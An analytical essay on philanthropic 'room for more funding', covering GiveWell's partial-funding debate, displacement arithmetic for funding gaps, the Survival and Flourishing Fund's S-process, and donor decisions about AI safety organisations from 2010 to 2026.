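In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman argued that it made little sense for Good Ventures to fund the top charities only partially. He argued that it should fund them fully unless it had better uses for its money, in which case it should stop funding them.

Whether a foundation should fill a top charity's funding gap can depend on how likely small donors are to fill it. Suppose the foundation judges that a dollar does 10 units of good at the top charity, 9 units in the last grant the foundation would make, and 4 units wherever small donors would otherwise give it. If small donors would have filled the gap, filling it first loses 5 units per dollar, because the foundation's dollar would have done 9 units elsewhere and the small donors' dollar now does only 4. If they would not have filled it, leaving it open loses 1 unit per dollar. The foundation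 should therefore leave the gap open if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that small donors will fill it.

This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption that small donors' next choice does only 4 units of good. If it also did 9, the foundation would gain nothing by leaving room for them. Hoffman saw that the argument needed this premise, and thought it implied either that other donors' alternatives were worthless or that GiveWell was taking the foundation's side against them. The first charge is too strong, since the argument only requires those alternatives to be worse than the foundation's. But GiveWell's explanation of the policy included no estimate of what individuals would have funded instead.

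In a longer series, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Hoffman compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. He asked why Good Ventures should assume, without testing it, that individuals would stop giving. He said it could instead fund the charities fully, survey other donors and change course if they left. GiveWell answered that it could negotiate a fair split with another large donor, but not with thousands of individuals. A trial of full funding would also have been hard to reverse if those individuals had got used to giving elsewhere.

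Hoffman thought that, even under splitting, Good Ventures' fair share was well over 80 per cent. The foundation could afford to give about $500 million a year, while other donors had given about $40 million through GiveWell in 2015, which would make its share 93 per cent. This probably overstates its share, because it compares everything the foundation could give to any cause with what individuals gave to GiveWell's charities alone. Hoffman called the estimate very rough and suggested asking donors about their whole charity budgets. Basing the split on recent gifts would also mean that Good Ventures would pay more if individuals gave less.

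Hoffman also argued that partial funding misled the public by implying both that Good Ventures considered these charities among the best uses of its money and that money for them was scarce. He proposed refunds for donors who felt deceived. GiveWell had published its reasoning, though few donors read long posts about the value of a foundation's last dollar. Someone who gave $100 after Good Ventures had announced its 2015 grants did add about $100 to the charity's income that year. Hoffman's complaint is stronger for 2016, when the foundation's main adviser thought that saving the money would probably do more good than giving it to the charities GiveWell was calling its best.

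### Gaps that carry over

Even the claim that a $100 gift added $100 was true only in the short run. Carl Shulman's *Annual splitting of funding gaps* (2016) considers a gap that stays open from one year to the next. If a small donor gives $100, next year's gap is $100 smaller, and a foundation that always pays half of the gap gives $50 less. It then gives $25 less and $12.50 less in the following two years. After three years the foundation has withdrawn $87.50, and the gift has added only $12.50. Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, also imagined a foundation that paid half of a $1 billion gap every day in December. By the end of the month, it would have left about 47 cents for everyone else.

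Some funding needs disappear before anyone meets them, perhaps because a planned project falls through. A gift that arrives in time prevents this loss. If a share x of the remaining need disappears each year, Shulman's series adds up to 2x ÷ (1 + x) times the gift's face value.

| Unmet need that disappears each year | Lasting effect of a $100 gift |
|---|---|
| 10% | $18.18 |
| 25% | $40.00 |
| 50% | $66.67 |

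GiveWell had considered a simpler version of this worry in 2014. It said the link between one year's gifts and the next year's grants was "very indirect and rough", because charities' circumstances changed so much and Good Ventures usually gave round sums. That is a reasonable defence of a funder that decides afresh each year, but a fixed rule of paying half makes the link much tighter. A commenter on Shulman's post noted that early money can help a young charity grow, which enlarges its later funding gaps, and Shulman agreed. Good Ventures also dropped the rule in 2016, before the effect could build up over several years.

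Displaced money can still do good elsewhere, and Shulman thought Good Ventures' last dollar had a good chance of doing more good than a dollar given to AMF. He mainly wanted GiveWell to correct its assurance that splitting avoided displacement. One crude remedy he suggested was for Good Ventures to pay half of only the new needs each year, so that it did not split the same gap again.

### Waiting for someone else

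Small donors can displace each other too. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* describes Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap. Each can fund something else if they learn that the other plans to give. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait, and the charity may go without money that either would have been willing to give.

In 2014, a donor told GiveWell in confidence that they would give $1 million to SCI, the deworming charity, which GiveWell thought should raise $6.3 million in total. If GiveWell had used this information to direct $1 million less from other donors to SCI, the donor would have regretted sharing it. If the donor had kept quiet and given last, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, and the donor agreed. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* (2016) similarly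 advises donors who agree that a gap deserves filling to divide it into fair shares. It warns that trying to be the donor of last resort burdens the organisations that have to wait.

A charity's apparent need depends on forecasts of what other funders will do. In 2015 GiveWell ranked AMF first partly because of the grants Good Ventures was about to make. Otherwise it would have ranked Deworm the World, a deworming programme, higher. Such forecasts can be badly wrong. In April 2023 GiveWell's median projection was that donors other than Open Philanthropy would give it $421 million in 2024, but they gave $307 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Governments can also withdraw funding, and GiveWell (2026) reports about $53 million in grants made in direct response to the 2025 cuts in foreign aid.

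In July 2026 Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures raised their support for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175 million to $1 billion. A commenter on *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, an essay by the head of a charity GiveWell has funded, suggested that other donors could now support smaller organisations and return later if GiveWell needed them. A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people had recently put GiveWell's limit for the year at $500 million to $600 million, and that GiveWell had roughly doubled its plans once it expected more money. The commenter answered that GiveWell had taken in more than it granted in most recent years, and said they would bet on the same for 2026.

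Before giving, donors may not need to know whether someone else would have filled the gap. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it chose the amount largely to bring its own funding bar closer to GiveWell's. It estimates that its new bar for global health is about 4.5 times the value of cash transfers in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's is 6. If both figures are right, and Coefficient Giving spends any savings on other global health grants at its bar, a gift to GiveWell would keep about three-quarters of its value even if it were certain to displace Coefficient Giving's money.

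## How do AI safety funders decide how much an organisation can use?

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can compare their funding bars in global health because both measure benefits as multiples of what a cash transfer achieves. AI safety funders have no such unit, so they estimate the value of extra money using evidence such as informed people's opinions of a group's plans, how long its reserves would last and whom it wants to hire. These judgements are rough, although the resulting grant amounts are often specified to the nearest thousand dollars.

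### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund turns opinions into grants with a procedure it calls the S-process, short for "simulation process". According to the fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, its funders agree on four to twelve "recommenders" for each round, who read the applications and meet several times. Most applicants have already passed a first check by then, because they normally need a small advance, called a speculation grant, to be sure of consideration. The rest of the process works roughly like this:

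1. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good each successive dollar would do. In 2021 the software built the curve from three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between.
2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he wants to defer to each of them. These curves set each recommender's budget.
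4. The software spends the budgets in turns. In 2021 each turn moved $1,000 from one recommender's budget to whichever applicant that recommender's curves then rated highest. One of the "applicants" was an option to hold the money for a later round, which served as a funding bar.
5. The funder decides whether to accept the results.

Suppose two recommenders, Ann and Ben, are considering a research lab and a policy group, and all their curves are straight lines. The funder gives Ann $1 million to allocate and Ben $600,000.

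| | Research lab | Policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's curve | 10 units for the first dollar, falling to 0 at $1 million | 6 units for the first dollar, falling to 0 at $3 million |
| Ben's curve | 0 units throughout | 8 units for the first dollar, falling to 0 at $2 million |
| Final grant | $600,000 | $1 million |

All of Ben's money goes to the policy group. Ann's goes to the lab until each organisation has $500,000, when she values the next dollar at 5 units in either place. After that, the software divides her money to keep those two values equal. She ends up giving $600,000 to the lab and $400,000 to the policy group, and values another dollar at 4 units in either place.

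If the software had averaged the two people's curves, the lab would have received $350,000. The process therefore helps an applicant with one strong supporter, which the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes as the intention. This suits a field in which nobody can measure results and a good idea may look odd to most people. But the lab would still have received $600,000 if Ben had thought it harmful instead of useless, unless he had persuaded Ann not to support it. The 2024 results mark with an asterisk the grants that recommenders wanted to disown publicly. The fund has also added a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves and that directed about a tenth of the money in 2025.

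The curves also give applicants a reason to ask for a lot. Suppose the lab persuades Ann that it could use $2 million instead of $1 million, and she still values its first dollar at 10. Her line now falls half as fast, so she values the dollar after the first $500,000 at 7.5 units instead of 5. The lab's grant rises from $600,000 to $1 million, although it may have said nothing new about what it would do with the first million. Ann could prevent this by bending her curve, but only if she noticed the problem.

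The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has twice found more to support than it expected. It recommended $19.01 million in 2024 against a forecast of $5 million to $15 million, and $34.33 million in 2025 against a forecast of $10 million to $20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the 2025 money at about 86 per cent.

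How much money an applicant seems able to use depends heavily on who is judging. The 2025 round had a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness, and all three panels could consider the same application. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, received about $1 million from the freedom panel, $12,000 from the main panel and nothing from the fairness panel.

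After the 2025 round, the fund reran its simulation, once with an extra $5 million and once with an extra $15 million, to show other donors where they might give. It published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would receive $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do, would receive $220,000 and then $990,000. This suggests the recommenders saw an urgent but limited need at SecureBio and a less urgent but much larger one at METR. But the fund also changed how it shared the last $10 million among recommenders, which may account for some of the difference.

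Part of the 2025 money came as matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises to add a set amount for each dollar others give, up to a limit. Of the $548,000 recommended for METR, $428,000 was in matching pledges. A small donor's gift can release more of Tallinn's money if METR would otherwise fall short of the limit, but not if other donors would have reached it anyway. Applicants who accepted pledges also scored better, because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise.

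Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs the discussion site LessWrong and helped develop the S-process, has since built Lightcone Commons, a similar system for several funders at once. Funders can defer to chosen evaluators and split the cost of projects they all want to support, without committing money in advance. The first round of grants had been decided by November 2026.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2021

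A grantmaking fund can use more money only if it receives enough good applications. In March 2021, Asya Bergal's *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* argued that her fund was receiving enough. Bergal, who had recently become its chair, expected to approve $1.5 million to $2 million in grants in the current round, which would use up most of the fund's balance. She compared the round with the last one of similar size.

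| | April 2019 | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 91 | 129 |
| Grants | 13 | 20 to 30 expected |
| Share of applications funded | 14% | 16% to 23% |
| Total | $875,150 | $1.5 million to $2 million expected |

She thought the fund might now spend $4 million to $8 million in the year without lowering its bar, up from her previous guess of $2 million.

Nobody had put a number on the bar, so the figures can test this claim only indirectly. The middle of Bergal's ranges is 25 grants averaging $70,000, close to the 2019 average of about $67,000. On those figures, the total doubled because the fund received 42 per cent more applications and approved a larger share of them. The extra applications are good evidence of room for more funding. The higher approval rate is harder to interpret, because Bergal told a reader that the typical application had not become much better. The fund may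 have received a greater number of excellent applications alongside the ordinary ones, or its standards may have slipped.

Bergal also considered whether changes to the team had affected its decisions. Two managers had left, three guest managers had joined, and a new way of organising discussions had made one manager feel less in control of the round. She believed the old team would have made similar decisions, because she had followed every grant closely and asked some of the old team's members for advice. This is reasonable evidence, although Bergal was herself responsible for keeping the standard.

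A commenter asked whether rejected applicants should take ordinary jobs and donate the money, since the fund apparently valued their work at less than the wage they had requested. Bergal answered that many of them could do useful work on a different project, but would need guidance that the fund had no time to give. The fund's room for more funding therefore depended on its managers' time as well as on the applications. If the managers had been able to spend more time on each applicant, they might have found more work that met the same standard.

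Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, estimated the funding gap for a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, in the comments. He guessed that it would want to spend $3 million to $6 million that year. It had $1.8 million and could expect about $1.4 million in donations by November, which left a gap of between zero and $2.8 million. His best guess for the gap was $1 million. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how many good applications would arrive.

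### Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute

Funders that give large sums to a single organisation can look at it more closely. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452, then worth just under $2 million, for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), which the institute's staff reviewed before publication.

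The institute spent about £1 million a year and had unrestricted reserves of about £327,000, enough for roughly four months. It planned to put £1 million of the grant into those reserves, raising them to £1.327 million, or about sixteen months' spending. The remaining £620,000 or so would support new junior staff.

GiveWell had treated very large reserves as a warning that a charity could not spend its money well, but Open Philanthropy saw a specific use for reserves at the institute. Most of the institute's income came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. With more in reserve, it could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant, or keep a researcher on between grants. The reserves could be useful even while unspent, because they let the institute make these commitments.

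The case for the junior staff was weaker. Open Philanthropy thought a large part of the institute's most important work came from Bostrom, whose research already had funding and who gave junior researchers fairly little guidance. It warned that the effect of extra money "may scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that doubling the institute's income might achieve much less than twice as much good. The grant could still be worthwhile if the new staff did useful work of their own or helped Bostrom produce more, and Open Philanthropy hoped for both.

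Open Philanthropy also listed questions to ask later, including whom the institute had hired, what they had produced and whether the reserves had been useful, all of which anyone can check.

The published reservations concern supervision, technical knowledge and the institute's limited experience with policy. They do not mention the university, which froze the institute's hiring three years later. Reserves protect a group from irregular income but do little to help if its host forbids it to hire. Grants have also grown. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to resist, was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

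### Why good groups still have gaps

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team of grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, tried to recruit more of them. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually means millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander, a recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, replied that he could name five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million each. They were METR; MATS; Palisade Research and Apollo Research, which both study dangerous behaviour in AI models; and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI.

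Alexander couldn't see how both funders' accounts could be right. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary staff who, in a month or two, move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. If this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, but if it's too hard for temporary staff to do well, the fund may be doing harm.

Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five groups, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not on the scale Alexander had in mind. Muehlhauser would not discuss them individually, but he gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving considers good might still have a funding gap.

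**The group wants other funders.** Money from other sources is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving, so a group that wants a variety of funders may not have enough of them. Many leading grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). If a group strictly keeps to this limit, an outside dollar can let Good Ventures add about another dollar, so a small donor's gift is worth more than its face value. The group gains less security if its funders all depend on the same industry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth exposed to AI, so a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce both men's giving at once.

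**Its remaining uses for money are below the bar.** Alexander's test was whether another $10 million would probably do more good than harm, which sets the bar at zero. A group can pass that test and still have no use for money that matches Coefficient Giving's last grant. A small donor who shares Coefficient Giving's judgement and can find something better has reason to give elsewhere. A donor who thinks Coefficient Giving underrates the group has good reason to fund it, since the largest funder probably won't.

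**A group may have only recently gained room for more funding.** Coefficient Giving may have funded it not long ago, and cannot check every grantee's needs every few months. Since then, the group might have found an excellent candidate or a new project. A small donor who knows the group well can act on this sooner than a foundation can, and filling the gap may be well above the foundation's bar for funding.

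Coefficient Giving may intend to consider a larger grant but have nobody free to review it. A donation then mainly supports the organisation until the review happens, which is valuable if it prevents a layoff or lets the organisation hire somebody who would otherwise go elsewhere. Coefficient Giving may later give less because of the donation. According to Muehlhauser, the money it saves might sit unused for a while, so freeing that money could have little value. But a donation that makes the review unnecessary also saves staff time, which is scarcer at Coefficient Giving than money.

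These gaps can look the same from outside, but the first, third and fourth can be excellent opportunities for a small donor, while the second may be a poor one. If Coefficient Giving has not filled a gap, it might not have looked at the group, or it might have looked and disliked what it found. Muehlhauser said he knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees that made him pessimistic about them, and another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving share some of this information with the fund. A donor can ask a group when Coefficient Giving last reviewed it, how much it requested and received, and whether it limits any one funder's share of its funding. Asking also helps donors avoid another mistake Muehlhauser mentioned, which is giving to a group without knowing that it has just won a very large grant.

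Muehlhauser's reply answers part of Alexander's puzzle. He expected most of his new staff's time to go to strategy and active grantmaking, such as identifying a missing project and looking for a founder. Giving another $2 million to a well-known group could be a poor use of their time even if it were fairly easy. That would make the Survival and Flourishing Fund useful, because its temporary recommenders can do the easier work. But the reply does not explain why Coefficient Giving could not also hire temporary reviewers, at least for funding gaps it already believes are above its bar for funding.

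When the fund simulated distributing an extra $15 million in 2025, it allocated $1.21 million to METR, $460,000 to Palisade, $380,000 to Tarbell and $220,000 to MATS. Apollo was not on the list. The four allocations total $2.27 million, compared with the $40 million that Alexander suggested for the same groups, at $10 million each. This suggests that in 2025 the recommenders saw better uses for money than a third or fourth million at any of these groups. It does not show that the larger sum would be wasted, since about fifty applicants were sharing the $15 million and the groups may have grown since.

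### Can outside donors do two to five times as much good?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could typically recommend opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons for this estimate but no calculation.

- Good Ventures chooses not to fund some strong opportunities, perhaps including work by conservative policy groups.
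- Many groups, especially in policy, benefit from having a variety of funders.
- Other donors can correct mistakes that Good Ventures and its advisers make.
- The whole field receives too little money. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropy spent about 20 times as much on reducing climate change.

A shortage of money in the field cannot support the claimed multiple, because it would also make Good Ventures' next dollar very valuable, and the multiple is measured against that dollar. Independent judgement is a good reason to welcome new donors, but it matters little for opportunities that Coefficient Giving itself recommends, because it has evidently not overlooked those. The multiple has to come mostly from what Good Ventures will not fund and from the value of having several funders.

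The second of these can be put into numbers. Count the good done by Good Ventures' last AI safety dollar as 1, and suppose a group would do V with each extra dollar. An outside dollar that lets Good Ventures add a dollar produces V directly. The added dollar also produces V, but Good Ventures gives up the 1 it would have achieved elsewhere. So:

value of the outside dollar = V + (V − 1) = 2V − 1

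This reaches 2 when V is 1.5, and 5 when V is 3. A dollar-for-dollar match therefore does not double the value of a gift by itself. If the group is no better than Good Ventures' last grant, V is 1 and the match adds nothing. (The formula leaves out any benefit from the group's greater independence, which could be large for a policy group that wants politicians of several parties to trust it.)

In late 2024 Todd guessed that groups Good Ventures will not fund had been able to reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the latest Survival and Flourishing Fund round. Todd had read the applications as a recommender in that round, but the estimate was one person's judgement about one set of applications.

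Putting Todd's range into the formula gives a multiple of exactly 2 to 5. But the two advantages rarely occur together, because Good Ventures won't match gifts to groups it refuses to fund. For groups that Good Ventures refuses to fund, Todd's figures support a multiple of 1.5 to 3. The lower half of Coefficient Giving's range therefore seems plausible, but a multiple of 5 would require an unusually good opportunity.

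Coefficient Giving also has an interest in the answer, because it wants to advise more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures that year, to over $200 million. But the claim is slightly unflattering to Good Ventures, its main funder, which makes it less likely to be just a sales pitch. The ratio can rise without outside opportunities improving, if Good Ventures spends much more on AI safety and its last grants become less valuable. Coefficient Giving was addressing people who give at least $250,000 a year, for whom it will assemble a set of recommendations. Somebody with $1,000 would have to find similar opportunities without that help.

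### Mowshowitz's list

Small donors can consult *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. In the post, he rates his confidence in each organisation and how much money it needs. A "low" funding need means that less than about $250,000 would probably cover it, "medium" means up to about $2 million, and "high" means the organisation could probably make good use of more than that.

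Separate ratings let him praise a group without sending it money. He has high confidence in the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, but lists its funding need as "None Right Now" because private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already provided enough. He rates a group's need as high only if he is confident it can use more money after the fund's grants. The ratings do not measure how much good the money would do or how quickly its value would fall.

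Mowshowitz also warns donors against considering only what their next dollar would fund. Donors who do this will favour a group that threatens to close its best programme over one that protects its best work and seeks funding for a minor project, which rewards the first group for behaving badly. He recommends giving some money for past achievements and not making trusted groups prove their value again every year. His argument is a sensible reason to consider how a grant will affect groups' future behaviour, but it does not show that a group with no use for more money should receive it.

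He discloses his conflicts of interest. He lists his own charity, Balsa Research, first and gives it a high confidence rating, telling readers he does so because he makes the rules. His favourite group is Lightcone Infrastructure. His writing appears on its website, he has long known the people who run it, and he sits on the board of a charity it used to belong to. He thinks it could use more than ten times its annual costs of about $3 million with excellent results.

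The fund's 2025 figures offer a partial check on this. Lightcone received $1.3 million, nearly all from the main panel. Mowshowitz sat on the freedom panel, which contributed only $26,000, so other people clearly thought well of the group too. But the simulation with an extra $15 million listed no more than $220,000 for Lightcone and the projects it hosts. The fund's recommenders apparently saw much less room for more funding at Lightcone than he does, although conflict-of-interest rules may have kept his view out of the total.

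His list also has a less visible bias, because he leaves out any group he thinks would be a poor choice or would not be helped by his full opinion. Readers therefore rarely see his objections and cannot tell a group he rejected from one he never examined. He also had too little time to investigate many applications seriously and relied on rules of thumb, so he encourages people to support good work they know about personally, especially if large funders would find it hard to recognise. The obvious opportunities probably have money already, and those that don't may have been turned down by someone who knew more.

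In 2025 Mowshowitz gave low priority to developing talent, because he saw plenty of direct work to fund and expected other people to pay for training. His panel recommended nothing for MATS, which received $289,000 from the main panel. He acknowledged an argument for giving training more weight, since employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have a lot of money to donate and the field would then need more people and projects to spend it on.

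## Where did the idea that a mission can run out of recruits come from?

Donors were asking whether AI safety had enough recruits long before the field had much money. The question came up on LessWrong in July 2010, in the comments under an essay about why people distrust capitalism. One commenter argued that the very rich sometimes do more for humanity's future than poorer people would with the same money. The commenter's example was Peter Thiel, an investor who had reportedly given the Singularity Institute more than everyone else combined. The mathematics graduate student who wrote the essay, posting as multifoliaterose, replied that it was unclear whether gifts to the institute did any good.

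Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the institute was valuable even if it produced no research. He saw its main use as drawing attention to the problem of building "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals are good for humanity. Few people would discover this problem by themselves, and those who did would be more willing to spend years on it if they saw others taking it seriously. He expected this to lead eventually to technical progress.

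Multifoliaterose agreed that this had worked so far. But he suspected that the institute had attracted "a very particular kind of person" and might have reached "near-saturation" among such people. A mission is saturated when it has already reached most of the people its present appeal is likely to draw. If the institute was close to that point, he thought it might have outlived the purpose Nesov described. He called this a question of room for more funding.

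Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Gifts to the institute do good mainly by drawing capable people's attention to Friendly AI.
2. The institute's appeal works on only one kind of person.
3. The institute has already reached nearly everyone of that kind.
4. An extra gift would pay for more of the same appeal.
5. Therefore an extra gift would bring in few new people and do little good.

Suppose 1,000 people would respond to the appeal, and each $100,000 of publicity reaches half of those who have not yet heard it. The first $100,000 brings in 500 people at $200 each. The fourth brings in about 62, at $1,600 each. A different appeal that worked on another 1,000 people would again bring in the first 500 at $200 each. New students also arrive every year, so even after nearly everyone has heard an appeal, the number who have not slowly grows again.

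Multifoliaterose played down the institute's research because very few people were thinking about Friendly AI, so the institute probably did not employ the best people for the work. The best mathematicians are many times as productive as ordinary ones, and he guessed that the same would be true in this field. But this reasoning also weakens his conclusion. If a few people do most of the good, finding even one of them could make a donation very valuable.

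### How good was the evidence?

In August 2010, multifoliaterose published *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, which explains why he thought the appeal was narrow. He had met many clever people in graduate school who he wished would take existential risk more seriously, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. He quoted a passage about who would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite hit Yudkowsky. A reader who claimed to be exceptionally easy to win over replied that things on LessWrong still kept setting off "red flags".

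This is reasonable evidence that the institute was putting off people outside its usual audience. It doesn't show that the institute had run out of people within that audience, and nobody in the discussion had tried to count them. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the institute (SIAI) reported that more than one brilliant, capable person had not got in touch because they doubted they were good enough. These people had already accepted the message, and a little encouragement might have recruited them.

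Widening the appeal has drawbacks too. In the July discussion, someone proposed an institute that would study the dangers of all kinds of AI, including job losses and hacked robots, to earn the trust of ordinary scientists. Nesov objected that safe robots had nothing to do with Friendly AI. A commenter writing a dissertation on moral robots agreed that the two were pretty much unrelated. A broader message might have brought in more people, but many of them would have wanted to work on something else.

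Michael Vassar, the institute's president, apparently thought that anyone put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's was too irrational to be much use. Multifoliaterose, who had corresponded with him, warned that he might have misunderstood Vassar's view. If Vassar did hold this view, it made saturation a more serious problem, because it ruled out the obvious remedy of appealing to other people.

By August multifoliaterose believed that donations to the institute did more harm than good, and he advised donors to withhold them until its staff were more careful about what they claimed. Shulman, who was working with the institute at the time, thought its overall effect on interest in existential risk was positive. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, multifoliaterose conceded that his series of posts had in a sense failed. In 2014 he added a note to the August post, saying he had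 based it on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute. He still considered his concerns legitimate but thought they no longer applied.

### The 2011 interviews

Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In February 2011 he asked Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, and others connected with the institute about its finances. They put its costs at around $500,000 a year and its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. The chief operating officer later added that the institute had received $631,794 in 2009 and that the 2010 total would be higher.

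Most of the spending was on people. The four full-time salaries came to $226,000 a year and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, for a total of about $406,000 a year.

Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do substantially more with substantially more money. He was told that it had no immediate plans for more funding, though it liked to keep a small surplus in case it met somebody it wanted to hire. A project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once the institute had the right groundwork and team.

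So the institute had little room for more funding in early 2011, but multifoliaterose's argument does not explain why. Even with thousands of potential supporters still to reach, it could have lacked the few people able to carry out such a project. The interview also casts doubt on his assumption that extra money would buy more of the same appeal, because the institute was already looking for ways to impress a different audience and at least one of them needed funding. This was the Persistent Problems Group, a proposed panel of recognised experts who would make sense of confusing subjects such as nutrition. The institute hoped that the panel would demonstrate its competence to outsiders, and its staff were trying to publish in academic journals for similar reasons.

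LessWrong readers discussed the notes under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011). One argued that the institute needed enough money to "snap up the right people as they come along" but couldn't expand in the way a health programme can. Health programmes can also have trouble expanding, as the Against Malaria Foundation soon discovered. Another reader found the argument plausible but wanted the institute to describe what its past fellows had achieved and say whether there were people it would hire if it could afford them. The hiring question would have been a useful test, because a charity has a much stronger claim to more money if it can already name the people it would hire.

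Jaan Tallinn had become a donor by then. According to the February interview, he had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, without finding anyone. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is the edited record of a telephone call that May and the emails that followed. Tallinn thought the institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing. He thought its most important contribution, by far, had been to point out the problem, which it was the first group to bring to his attention. But he considered tools for making AI safe clearly more valuable than awareness, and he wanted the institute to think about how more money could "scale the search for the answers".

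If Tallinn was right, a saturated audience was a weak reason to stop giving, because an institute that has already found most of its possible recruits may still need money to pay them. But research is worth funding only if somebody can eventually use the results, and Karnofsky compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded Anthropic, suspected that the institute's concepts might not apply at all to what actually happened.

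Tallinn is a good reason not to judge publicity by the number of people it attracts. In 2025 the fund that organises his grant rounds recommended grants totalling nearly seventy times what the institute cost to run in 2011. Reaching one such person can be worth more than reaching hundreds of others, and a donor can't tell in advance whether the next $100,000 of publicity will reach one.

### Karnofsky's critique

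In January 2012, Karnofsky told a reader in a comment under his 2010 GiveWell blog post that the institute had first implied it had no room for more funding. Its representatives had since implied that it did, but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail.

The institute had new leaders by this time, and they objected to the February interview. Muehlhauser, now at Coefficient Giving, had become executive director in November 2011. He said Murray's answers had not represented the institute's positions well, and that it had since published a strategic plan. Louie Helm, its director of development, complained that Karnofsky had chosen to interview someone who ran a student summer programme, and compared this to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America.

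Karnofsky replied that Vassar had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer had both sent corrections before he published the notes. Helm said he had not known this. The interview is therefore probably a fair record of what the institute thought in February 2011, although its plans may well have changed during the year.

When the institute did publish a list of plans for donors to support, the list did not make it much clearer what an extra donation would achieve. The first item was the Singularity Summit and the second was a new website. A sympathetic reader pointed out that the Summit generally broke even, so one more donation would not decide whether it took place.

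In a long post on LessWrong, Karnofsky (2012) was less concerned with whether the institute had uses for money than with whether it would use money well. He thought there was over a 90 per cent chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant, and he saw little in its staff's achievements to suggest that they were suited to the task. He also thought it gave low priority to engaging its critics, as opposed to people "naturally drawn to it". This is close to multifoliaterose's complaint and suggests how an appeal might become saturated, since a group that talks mostly to people who already agree with it has little chance to learn what would persuade anyone else.

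Karnofsky did not think donors should support an organisation merely because it was the only one working on a cause they cared about. He suggested that they pay into a donor-advised fund, an account from which donors can make grants later, and make clear that the money was for reducing existential risk. Multifoliaterose had suggested much the same in 2010. A better organisation could then be funded from these accounts, and the Singularity Institute would have a reason to improve.

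Donors who wait for an organisation to improve withhold money it needs to improve. One commenter argued that the institute's recent progress could not have happened if everyone had waited to see it before giving. Another answered that the extra money had arrived several years before the progress and had meanwhile attracted "a mix of parasites (the theft) and talent". Someone in the 2010 discussion had proposed the opposite of Karnofsky's policy, saying that donors should demand nothing of the existing groups until a rival appeared, and then fund the rival to create some competition. Which policy is better depends largely on whether anyone would start a rival without being asked, and neither side had much evidence about that.

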